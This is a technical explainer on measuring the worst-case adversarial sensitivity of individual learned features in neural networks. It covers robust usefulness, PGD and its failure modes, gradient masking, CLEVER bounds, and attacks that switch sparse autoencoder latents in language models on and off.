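# Measuring the Worst-Case Sensitivity of a Single Learned Feature

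## What a robustness score for one feature measures

A learned feature is a quantity that a neural network computes internally, and its worst-case sensitivity is the largest change that a small alteration of the network's input can cause in it. An image classifier computes many features between the pixels and the label. A slight change to the image barely affects some of them but moves others across their whole range. Researchers score features by this sensitivity because alterations too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image.

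Such images are adversarial examples. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, define an adversarial example as an altered input that is close to the original but misclassified by a classifier that was right about the original. The alteration is an adversarial perturbation, written δ, so the network receives x + δ instead of x. The perturbation set Δ contains the perturbations available to the adversary, usually every δ whose norm is at most some budget ε. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

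### Features, and the classifier as a weighted sum

A deep classifier typically ends in a linear layer that reads the activations of the layer before it, the penultimate layer. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call this the representation layer and call each of its units a feature. The definition that most later work adopts is broader. For Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers, including one that measures how furry an image is. A classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, then takes the form

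C(x) = sign( b + w₁·f₁(x) + … + wₙ·fₙ(x) ),

where b is a constant and the w's are weights. In a deep network the f's are the penultimate activations.

A robustness score describes a feature, which is a function of the input, rather than anything in the image itself. Springer and colleagues use the separate term "pattern" for a set of inputs, such as all images that contain a stop sign. Two networks can both respond to stop signs through features that differ greatly in sensitivity.

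Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so E[f(x)] = 0 and E[f(x)²] = 1, where E is the average over inputs and labels. The definitions that follow therefore don't depend on the units of f, although dividing by a standard deviation can introduce errors.

The usefulness of a feature is E[y·f(x)], the average product of label and feature. After the normalization it cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the feature equals the label on every input. A feature with negative usefulness becomes useful when one flips its sign. Robust usefulness is the same average with an adversary present:

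E[ inf y·f(x+δ) ], with the infimum over all δ in Δ(x).

For each input, the adversary picks the δ that makes the product as small as possible, and these minimum values are then averaged over the inputs. If the average is at least some γ > 0, the feature is γ-robustly useful. A useful, non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, which means the adversary can make its average correlation with the label negative.

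Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers can learn from non-robust features alone. They took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and perturbed each one slightly until a standard network assigned it to a wrong class, which was the same for all images of a given true class. They then labelled each image with that wrong class and trained a new classifier on the result. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled, but the new classifier got 43.7% of the unaltered test images right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by chance. When they picked the wrong classes at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%. In the first version, the robust features were consistently paired with the wrong label, so the accuracy had to come from the non-robust ones. However, the experiment manipulates all the non-robust features together and doesn't give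 a score for any single one.

The definitions extend to more than two classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) lets a feature output one number per class and averages the number for the correct class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a feature tied to one class as nonrobust if the perturbation makes it correlate with another class. The two-label version needs less arithmetic and loses nothing that matters here.

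### Four quantities under one name

Robust usefulness is only one of the things that people mean by the robustness of a feature. The simplest alternative ignores labels altogether. The sensitivity of f at an input x is

S(x) = sup |f(x+δ) − f(x)|, with the supremum over all δ in Δ,

the furthest that any allowed perturbation can move the feature's value. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) scores features in this spirit, by the mean distortion of a layer's values under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps and returns to the perturbation set whenever it leaves it. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does something similar for sparse autoencoder latents, which are learned features that stay at zero on most inputs. One of its tests looks for the largest change in any direction.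 Another tries to make the latents of one input resemble those of an unrelated input.

Papers use "sensitivity" for different quantities. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, use it for a neuron's effect on the model's output, rather than the input's effect on the neuron. They perturb the neuron's output directly and measure how well the model's output resists the change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, compare a neuron's behaviour on ordinary inputs with its behaviour on adversarial examples. That is closer to S(x), but a perturbation that fools the classifier need not be the one that moves a given neuron furthest.

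No perturbation can lower y·f(x) by more than S(x), so robust usefulness is at least usefulness minus average sensitivity. Robust usefulness can therefore be low because the feature is very sensitive or because it has little to do with the label. The second case does occur. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to tell drones from everything else, and concluded in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* that training can produce features that are neither useful nor robust.

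A third quantity is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a given change in the feature, rather than the change produced within a given budget. The change may be a flip of the feature's sign or, for a ReLU neuron, which outputs max(0, z) for some weighted sum z, the neuron's switching on or off. If z = w·x + b is a linear function of the input, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives the exact distance to the switch as |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. The dual norm depends on how one measures the perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives it as the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ perturbations and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 perturbations, where size is the sum of the absolute changes. For ℓ2 perturbations it is the ordinary length of w. With w = (3, 4) and z = 1, the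 neuron is 1/7 ≈ 0.14 from switching off in ℓ∞, 0.20 in ℓ2 and 0.25 in ℓ1. A sign flip and a switch are different events for the same neuron because, once one has subtracted the mean, the feature's sign changes at the average activation, whereas the neuron switches at z = 0.

Tsilivis and Kempe use a fourth quantity, accuracy. They treat the feature as a classifier that predicts +1 when f is positive and −1 when it is negative. The feature's usefulness is its accuracy, and its robustness is the share of inputs on which the prediction stays correct under every allowed perturbation. They chose accuracy over correlation because it extends naturally to many classes. They count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack is bounded away from zero, which is a weak requirement.

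A small example shows how much these can differ. Each input consists of two numbers. Feature A is the first number, feature B is the second, and the adversary can move each by up to 0.5. The two labels are equally common, and in both classes the products of label and feature have the following values.

- For A, the product is 0.2 on half the inputs and 1.4 on the other half.
- For B, it is 0.6 on nine inputs in ten and −2.6 on the tenth.

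Both features have mean zero and variance one (for A, half of 0.04 + 1.96; for B, 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 6.76).

| Quantity | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Sensitivity at every input | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smallest sign-flipping perturbation, on average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Robust usefulness | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Accuracy of the sign under attack | 50% | 90% |

Sensitivity and flip distance do not distinguish A from B. A is robust and B is not when measured by robust usefulness, but B scores far higher on accuracy under attack. The two measures disagree because robust usefulness weights each input by the size of the feature's value, so B's one large wrong value in ten outweighs its nine small right ones, while accuracy weights all inputs equally. Neither measure is a mistake, but whether a claim such as "feature B is not robust" is true depends on which one is meant.

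### Shifted means and overlapping classes

The label-based scores are also ambiguous about what the adversary must achieve. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies linear classifiers in which each input coordinate is a feature. It calls a coordinate non-robust when |μ| ≤ ε, where the coordinate's mean is μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. An ℓ∞ adversary can push every point by ε towards the other class, so the two means meet or cross exactly when ε is at least |μ|. Except when |μ| = ε, this criterion agrees with the sign of robust usefulness, because the attack lowers the average of y·x from |μ| to |μ| − ε (after a sign flip if μ is negative) and dividing by a standard deviation does not change the sign.

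In an appendix, Balcan and colleagues give an alternative definition, in which a feature is non-robust if some allowed perturbation brings the two class distributions close together under a chosen measure of distance. They describe two cases where the two definitions give different results.

In one case, the class means lie 2.1ε apart. The adversary can close 2ε of the gap, so the means never cross and the feature passes the mean test, but the two distributions end up overlapping heavily. For example, suppose ε = 0.1, the class means are ±0.105, and each class has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Before the attack, the sign of the feature is almost always right. After it, the means are ±0.005, a quarter of a standard deviation from zero, and the sign is right about 60% of the time. The feature's usefulness was 0.98 and its robust usefulness is 0.05, which is still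 positive.

In the other case, the two classes have the same mean but differently shaped distributions. Suppose the feature is always 0 in class −1 and is either −1 or +1, equally often, in class +1. Its usefulness is zero, so it fails every test based on means. But with ε = 0.1, no perturbation can make 0 indistinguishable from ±1, and a later layer that took the absolute value would separate the classes perfectly even under attack. A final linear layer cannot take absolute values, so the mean-based definition suits penultimate features better than features from earlier layers, which the network can still transform nonlinearly.

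### Linear features, where the answer is exact

For most features of a deep network nobody can write down robust usefulness in closed form. Linear features are the exception, and Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived the formula in a comment on Ilyas and colleagues. Let the inputs have mean zero and let Σ = E[xxᵀ] be their covariance matrix. For a vector of weights a, the feature is

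f(x) = a·x / ‖a‖Σ, where ‖a‖Σ = √(aᵀΣa).

The denominator is the standard deviation of a·x, so f has variance one as required. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Because f is linear, f(x+δ) = f(x) + f(δ).
2. The term y·f(x) does not depend on δ, so it comes out of the infimum. What remains is the infimum of y·a·δ / ‖a‖Σ.
3. The label y is +1 or −1, and whenever δ is an allowed perturbation so is −δ. The label therefore makes no difference to the infimum and drops out.
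4. The smallest value of a·δ over all δ of norm at most ε is −ε‖a‖∗. This is the definition of the dual norm ‖a‖∗.

The result is

robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖Σ.

The term on the right is also the feature's sensitivity, and it is the same at every input. For a linear feature, the inequality in the previous section becomes an equality, so robust usefulness equals usefulness minus sensitivity.

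For example, suppose two features each read a different input coordinate, and the coordinates are uncorrelated with standard deviations 2 and 0.1. The features have usefulness 0.6 and 0.3, and the budget is ε = 0.1. Because each feature reads a single coordinate, ‖a‖∗ = 1 under any of the usual norms. The first feature loses 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.55. The second loses 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1, which leaves −0.7. The adversary moves each coordinate by 0.1, which is a twentieth of a standard deviation for the first and a full standard deviation for the second.

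A feature's robustness therefore depends on how much the data vary along its direction compared with how far the adversary can push along it. Goh plotted usefulness and robustness for classifying trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the data, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Under an ℓ2 adversary, the high-frequency directions were both less useful and less robust. No direction in the plot was both useful and non-robust, so Goh had to construct such features by combining directions. Ilyas and colleagues reach a compatible result for two Gaussian classes. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss that their adversary causes is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. Tsilivis and Kempe, who derive their features from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks, also found that the features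 with the largest eigenvalues tend to be the robust ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) assumes the same relation in its synthetic data, which have high-amplitude robust features and a larger number of low-amplitude non-robust ones, so it adds no independent support.

For a nonlinear feature, replacing a with the gradient at x gives a good approximation of the sensitivity at x when ε is small. The faster the gradient changes near x, the smaller ε has to be.

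### The choices behind every score

Anyone who reports a robustness score for a feature has settled four matters, whether or not the report mentions them.

A feature's robustness score depends partly on the search method. Outside the linear case, researchers have to search for the damaging perturbation, and some searches are stronger than others. Tsilivis and Kempe attack each feature with a single gradient step, while *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* uses PGD. The score also depends on the unit of measurement, since a change of 0.5 in raw activation may be a tenth of a standard deviation for one neuron and five standard deviations for another. Finally, it depends on the direction chosen as the feature, which can be a single neuron, a weighted sum of neurons or a sparse autoencoder latent. The features Tsilivis and Kempe study are not neurons.

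The last is the perturbation set, and the linear formula shows its effect in isolation. In an image of 100 uncorrelated pixels, each with standard deviation 1, two features could both have usefulness 0.5, one reading a single pixel and the other summing all 100. The sum has standard deviation 10, and its dual norm is 10 against an ℓ2 adversary and 100 against an ℓ∞ adversary, who can change all the pixels at once.

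| Perturbation set | Robust usefulness, single pixel | Robust usefulness, sum of 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first two rows use the same ε but give different values for the sum. This comparison is arguably unfair, because a budget of 0.1 means something different in each norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proposes converting an ℓ∞ budget to an ℓp budget by multiplying it by d to the power 1/p, where d is the number of input coordinates. With d = 100 and p = 2, the factor is 10, which gives the third row. The two norms now give the same value for the sum but different values for the single pixel, since an ℓ2 adversary can use the whole budget on one pixel. No conversion can make the two norms give equal values for both features, because the ratio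 between the two dual norms differs from feature to feature.

The drone classifiers of Lau and colleagues show the same dependence in trained networks, though the attacks target the whole classifier rather than a single feature. An ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.25, a setting they took from Ilyas and colleagues, had no real effect. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 had a mild effect. At ℓ∞ with ε = 0.25, about sixteen times larger, performance fell almost to chance for most of the models. Lau and colleagues take this last result as evidence that the models learn non-robust features, a conclusion that the first setting alone would not have supported.

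The coordinates of the budget matter as much as the norm. Many networks receive pixels standardized by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation σ. If the budget ε describes changes to the raw image, it must also be divided by σ. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of image classifiers for financial data, explicitly uses ε/σ in standardized space. This conversion leaves every score unchanged, but using the original ε in standardized space defines a different adversary. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) makes the same point for regression, where rescaling the inputs is equivalent to rescaling the region in which the adversary may move.

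The size of the effect follows from a formula in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021). If the adversary must keep the norm of Ωδ below ε, for an invertible matrix Ω, then the worst case of a·δ is −ε times the dual norm of Ω⁻¹a. Standardizing corresponds to an Ω that divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so Ω⁻¹ multiplies each weight by that standard deviation. For a feature that reads one coordinate, the standard deviation now appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Both features in the earlier example therefore lose exactly 0.1 under standardization, which changes the first score from 0.55 to 0.5 and the second from −0.7 to 0.2. The second feature now counts as robust, although the data and the function are the same. The discrepancy is easy to overlook for images. With σ = 0.25, a budget of 8/255 on raw pixels corresponds to about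 0.125 on standardized ones, so entering 8/255 directly in standardized space tests the feature against a raw-pixel budget of 2/255.

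## What an attack on a single feature can and cannot show

An attack on a feature f at an input x searches the perturbation set Δ for a δ that changes the feature's value as much as possible. Whichever δ the search returns, the change it causes cannot exceed the largest change available, so

|f(x+δ) − f(x)| ≤ S(x).

If a perturbation δ moves a neuron's activation by 0.7 at an input x, the sensitivity at x is at least 0.7, and anyone can check this by running the network on x and x + δ. If the best perturbation the search found moves the activation by only 0.01, that doesn't show that the feature is robust, because the search may have missed a perturbation that moves it by 5.

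For scores on which a high value means robustness, the error is upward instead. A search that misses the worst perturbation leaves y·f(x+δ) too high, so an attack gives an upper bound on robust usefulness. It also gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that flips a feature's sign. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, notes that attacks on whole classifiers likewise give an upper bound on the perturbation needed to fool a model, whereas a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but establishing the claim requires showing that no attack can succeed.

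### Projected gradient descent on one feature

Researchers usually aim PGD at a classifier's loss. Aimed at a single feature with an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. Move every coordinate of δ by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
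4. Clip each coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For images, also clip the pixels of x + δ to valid values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and record the largest change in f along the way.
6. Run the search again with the signs in step 3 reversed, since sensitivity counts falls as well as rises, and then from other starting points. The score is the largest change over all runs.

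For robust usefulness, only the direction that lowers y·f matters. With one step of size ε from δ = 0, the procedure becomes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On a linear feature, that single step gives the exact sensitivity because the gradient is the same everywhere.

Nonlinear features are harder even in one dimension. Suppose a feature reads a single coordinate t and has the value

f(t) = ReLU(t) + 5·ReLU(−t − 0.6).

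At t = 0.1 the feature equals 0.1. With ε = 1 the adversary can reach any t between −0.9 and 1.1. The outcome of a search for higher values depends on where it starts.

| Starting point | Share of random starts | End of the search | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to −0.6 | 15% | t = −0.9 | 1.4 |
| −0.6 to 0 | 30% | the starting point | 0.1 |
| 0 to 1.1 | 55% | t = 1.1 | 1.0 |

The sensitivity is 1.4, but a search that starts at the original input climbs to the right and returns 1.0. A search for lower values stops at 0 and returns 0.1. Ten random starts miss the true maximum about 20% of the time (0.85^10), and twenty miss it about 4%.

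The number and size of the steps also limit how far a search can move each pixel. In *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, the search on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, took 20 steps of 0.01. Starting from the original image, it could move a pixel by at most 0.2, and only if every step moved it in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of ε/√10, which total about 3.2ε and leave some room for changes of direction.

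### Unequal attack strength and false rankings

Underestimates can distort comparisons between features, because there is no reason to expect an attack to underestimate every feature's sensitivity by the same proportion.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share that the attack recovers | 60% | 95% |
| Measured sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Feature A is more sensitive than feature B (1.0 against 0.8), but the attack recovers 60% of A's sensitivity and 95% of B's, so B measures higher (0.76 against 0.60). The order reverses whenever the ratio of A's recovered share to B's (here 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63) is smaller than the ratio of B's true sensitivity to A's (here 0.8).

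Even rough knowledge of the attack's strength might not be enough to rank features A and B. If a researcher knew that the attack recovers between 60% and 95% of every feature's sensitivity, a measurement of 0.60 for A would imply a true sensitivity between 0.63 and 1.00, and a measurement of 0.76 for B would imply one between 0.80 and 1.27. These ranges overlap, so either could be the more sensitive feature. In practice nobody knows the recovered share, because computing it requires the true sensitivity. A researcher can establish that A is more sensitive than B only if the measured change for A exceeds a certified upper bound for B, which an attack doesn't provide.

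*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) gives some reason to expect unequal recovery. It studies gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are of little use for finding them. It treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring how much each network has. The paper concerns differences between networks, but differences between neurons in one network seem at least as likely, because some neurons are inactive on a given input and others are not.

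Reversals of this kind do occur, although the documented ones involve whole networks. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* compares two networks on CIFAR-10. The first had ordinary adversarial training, which includes perturbed examples in the training set, here generated by FGSM. The second had the same training plus a penalty on the distortion of its features. The first network was more accurate under FGSM, at 85.3% against 65.1%, but less accurate under PGD, at 10.4% against 34.4%. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have favored the network that was less accurate under PGD. On MNIST, the network with ordinary adversarial training had 94.9% accuracy under FGSM and 6.1% under PGD.

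### When the gradient gives no direction

PGD most often fails on a single neuron because the gradient is zero. A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation z outputs zero, and its output stays at zero when the input changes slightly, so PGD has no direction to follow.

A ReLU neuron with pre-activation z = w·x + b, where w = (3, 4), outputs 0 at an input where z = −1. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can raise z by (3 + 4) × 0.5 = 3.5, which raises the output to 2.5. PGD started from δ = 0 returns a change of exactly 0 because the gradient there is zero. A random start helps, since about 26% of random perturbations within the budget activate the neuron and give PGD a nonzero gradient.

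Random starts stop helping when a neuron has many inputs. Consider a neuron that weights all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally. If each perturbation value is uniform between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the resulting change in z is 1/√(3 × 3,072) = 1/96 of the largest change an adversary can cause. Suppose a worst-case perturbation of size ε/10 is enough to switch the neuron on. A random perturbation would have to change z by 9.6 standard deviations to do the same, which for practical purposes never happens. PGD would therefore score this neuron as perfectly insensitive, however many restarts it used.

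The usual fix is to follow the gradient of the pre-activation z instead of the output's. Raising z never lowers the output, and the gradient of z does not vanish just because the neuron is off. This fully solves the problem when z is a linear function of the input. Deeper in a network, z depends on other ReLU neurons, and the problem partly remains if the relevant ones are also off.

Saturation has a similar effect on neurons with a sigmoid or tanh activation, whose output flattens out at large inputs. The signed step in PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it still works when the gradient is small, but the gradient gives no direction when it rounds to zero. In single-precision arithmetic, a sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 17. The slope is computed as the output times one minus the output, so it becomes zero. Goodfellow notes that such numerical saturation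 had already interfered with tests of defences against adversarial examples.

### Perturbations borrowed from the classifier

Many published feature scores skip the search on the feature altogether and reuse perturbations made against the classifier. Zhang and colleagues compute their neuron sensitivity from such perturbations:

σ(F) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁ / dim F(xᵢ).

Here x₁ to x_N are ordinary inputs, xᵢ′ is the adversarial example that an attack on the classifier made from xᵢ, and F(xᵢ) is the neuron's output. In their convolutional networks, a "neuron" is a whole channel, with one value for each position in the image. The norm adds up the absolute changes over these positions, and dim F(xᵢ) is the number of positions, so the fraction is the average absolute change per position. For a neuron with a single value, σ is at most the average of S(x) and can be far below it.

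For example, suppose a network has two linear neurons, P = x₁ + x₂ and Q = x₁ − x₂, and the classifier's score is P + 0.1·Q, which equals 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the perturbation that lowers the score most is (−0.1, −0.1). It changes P by 0.2 and doesn't change Q, so the measured sensitivity is 0.2 for P and 0 for Q. The true sensitivity of both is 0.2, because the perturbation (0.1, −0.1) changes Q by that much.

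One of Zhang and colleagues' own results shows this dependence on the attack. They ran attacks that pushed images towards a chosen wrong class, and listed the most sensitive neurons in each layer separately for ten target classes. The lists were similar in the lower layers but differed a lot in the upper layers. The definition of S(x) doesn't include a target class, so a list that changes with the target reflects how the attack uses the neurons as well as how sensitive they are.

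To find out which neurons take part in a misclassification, it makes sense to look at perturbations that cause one. Zhang and colleagues report that neurons with a high σ also tend to contribute more to the wrong class, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Some of this correlation probably results from the attack itself, which raises the target class's score by moving neurons with large weights on that class.

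The same ambiguity affects comparisons between networks. In the last convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 network, perturbations with ε = 8 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) changed the most sensitive neurons' outputs by 188% of their original size on average. After adversarial training, the figure was 66%. The neurons may have become less sensitive, but the perturbations come from attacks on each network's loss, so the figure would also fall if the attacks had become worse at finding perturbations that change these neurons' outputs.

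### Obfuscated gradients and how to notice them

The best evidence that a failed search can be mistaken for robustness comes from defences of whole classifiers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that had been presented, without proof, as robust against an adversary with full access to the network. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Some defences contained operations with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, or computed their output through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets set in the original papers.

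One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows a reversed ranking at full scale. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This has no useful gradient, and the defence's inventors tested it with their own attack. Under that attack, the encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding unchanged but computed gradients as if it were a smooth ramp, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50%, so the encoding, which had looked like a large improvement, made the model less robust.

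They also list signs that an attack is failing. The list is about classifiers, but each item has a counterpart for a single feature.

| Sign for a classifier | Counterpart for a feature |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | One large step moves the feature further than many small ones |
| Attacks without gradient access beat attacks with it | Perturbations made on another network move the feature further |
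| Unlimited perturbations fall short of 100% success | With no budget, the search ends below a value that the feature reaches on some real input |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Random perturbations move the feature further than PGD does |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The measured change stays flat as ε grows |

The third row is especially useful for features because an adversary with no limit on perturbation size could replace the image with any other image. If a neuron's activation reaches 9 on any test image, an unlimited search that stalls at 4 has failed to find the maximum.

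A clean result on all five does not rule out gradient obfuscation. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, and argue that it isn't one because it doesn't cover every case of obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might not cover all cases. False alarms are also possible. For example, a neuron that outputs zero on every possible input gives a flat curve as ε grows, and that curve is correct.

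Athalye and colleagues recommend designing attacks for the particular defence after its details are final, without artificially limiting the adversary's computation. They also recommend running several attacks and keeping the best result for each input before averaging. Suppose one attack moves a feature by 0.9 and 0.1 on two inputs, and another moves it by 0.2 and 0.8. Each attack averages 0.5, but the best results for each input average 0.85, which gives a better lower bound without running any more attacks.

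Recent work on language models follows this advice in part. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) ran one attack that uses gradients and one that doesn't. When they increased the number of steps from 500 to 1,500, one of the success rates they measured rose from 24% to 64%.

### CLEVER and the estimate of a bound

Attacks give only one side of the inequality. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates the other side without running an attack. Let g be the classifier's output for the predicted class minus its output for some other class, and let L be the largest dual norm of g's gradient anywhere within a given distance of x. Within that distance, a perturbation of size r can lower g by at most L·r, so it cannot change the prediction to the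 other class unless r is at least g(x)/L. If g(x) = 2 and L = 10, for example, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the prediction to that class. For a single feature, the same reasoning gives S(x) ≤ ε·L, where L is now computed from the feature's gradient.

This bound is valid if L is correct, but finding the largest gradient in a high-dimensional region is itself a hard search problem. Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points around x and keep the largest gradient norm in each batch. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these 500 maxima and use that upper end as L.

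Sampling can succeed where PGD fails. For the feature f(t) = ReLU(t) + 5·ReLU(−t − 0.6), the gradient has size 5 at 15% of random points, so the sample is practically certain to include some of them. The resulting estimate, L = 5, gives S(x) ≤ 5, which is loose but correct because the true value is 1.4. PGD started from the original input returned 1.0, which is too low.

Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a counterexample that rounds every input to one of 255 levels before it enters the network. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is now zero nearly everywhere, so CLEVER finds no slope and rates the network as extremely robust. The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. In one dimension, if the ramps take up one ten-millionth of the line, there is about a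 95% chance that all 512,000 sampled points miss them. The user then gets an estimate of zero for L, without any warning, although the slope on the ramps is ten million times that of the original function.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. These designers can compute gradients as if the rounding step were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer image classifier. The average score for a randomly chosen target class was 0.36 without rounding, 0.26 when they cut the colour depth from eight bits to three, and 0.28 with JPEG compression, so neither step inflated the score. They added that CLEVER uses the network's outputs before the final softmax, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and that its many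 random samples should not all fall in small regions with misleading gradients.

The reply deals with the rounding step, but Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows about such a problem may be able to remove it. His complaint about undetected failures still stands, and reading the outputs before the softmax does not fix saturation in hidden neurons. The original CLEVER paper also contains direct evidence that the score is not a lower bound. A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of an adversarial example that an attack has found. For ℓ2 perturbations of the Inception-v3 image classifier, the score exceeded that size on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small, and for two other networks it occurred on at most 4% of images. CLEVER may be quite good as an estimate, but it cannot rule out a large sensitivity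 in any particular feature.

### Single latents of a sparse autoencoder

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the most direct attack on individual learned features in a language model. The features are SAE latents, and the perturbation set is discrete. The adversary may replace one token (a word or part of a word) in a short text or append one token at the end. An attack succeeds only if it activates an inactive latent or reduces an active one to zero. The experiments therefore record whether a latent switches on or off, but do not measure S(x).

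An SAE latent has the same zero-gradient problem as an inactive ReLU neuron, because the last step of the encoder sets most latents to zero. The study avoids this by taking gradients before that step. In each of ten rounds, the search uses the gradient to shortlist 300 promising tokens for a position, tries 100 candidate texts drawn from the shortlist, and keeps the best. It scores candidates by the latent's rank among all latents. Each test covers five latents. In "targeted" tests, the researchers pick latents that are active on an unrelated second text and inactive on the first, or the reverse. In "untargeted" tests, they pick the latents with the highest or lowest values on the first text.

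The attack manipulated over 60% of the selected latents, and about 90% in the tests that tried to switch latents off. In the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut", replacing "bounce" with "estate" raised one latent from rank 9,715 to rank 9. That latent ranks third on an unrelated headline about a baseball stadium. The attack also switched off latents with clear human-readable descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents. The study gives examples of these but no success rate. All these results are for particular published autoencoders, and retraining one from a different random seed would produce a partly different set of latents.

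The percentages understate what a worst-case adversary could do because the study attacks each token position separately and averages over positions. A text of 15 tokens allows 16 attacks, one for each token and one for the appended token. If ten of them succeed, the latent scores 62.5%, even though an adversary who could choose the position would always succeed on that text.

As a control, the researchers asked another language model for 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. None of the selected latents switched on or off for any of the five combinations of model and autoencoder, compared with 60% or more under the attack. Ordinary variation therefore reveals little about the worst case. The full set of active latents was less stable, overlapping the original set by only 66% to 73%. However, synonyms keep the meaning of the text, whereas replacing "bounce" with "estate"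 does not, so some latents may have switched under the attack because the text really had changed its subject. A second control using random unrelated words would have been useful. Simple classifiers trained on the language model's activations still recognized the broad topic or tone after the attack, with the rate of misses rising by at most 4.5 percentage points. This only partly answers the concern, because a broad topic such as "business news" is much coarser than what a single latent responds to.

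The attack consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest values on a given text. The researchers think these are most likely dead latents, which no input can activate and which are common in published autoencoders. That is plausible, especially since the same search did switch on latents known to be active on another text. But two other explanations fit the result equally well, because the attack would return "no change" in all three cases. A latent could fire on other texts but be robust on this one, so that no one-token change activates it. Or a suitable token could exist and the search could have missed it, which is more likely for latents that start furthest from the threshold.

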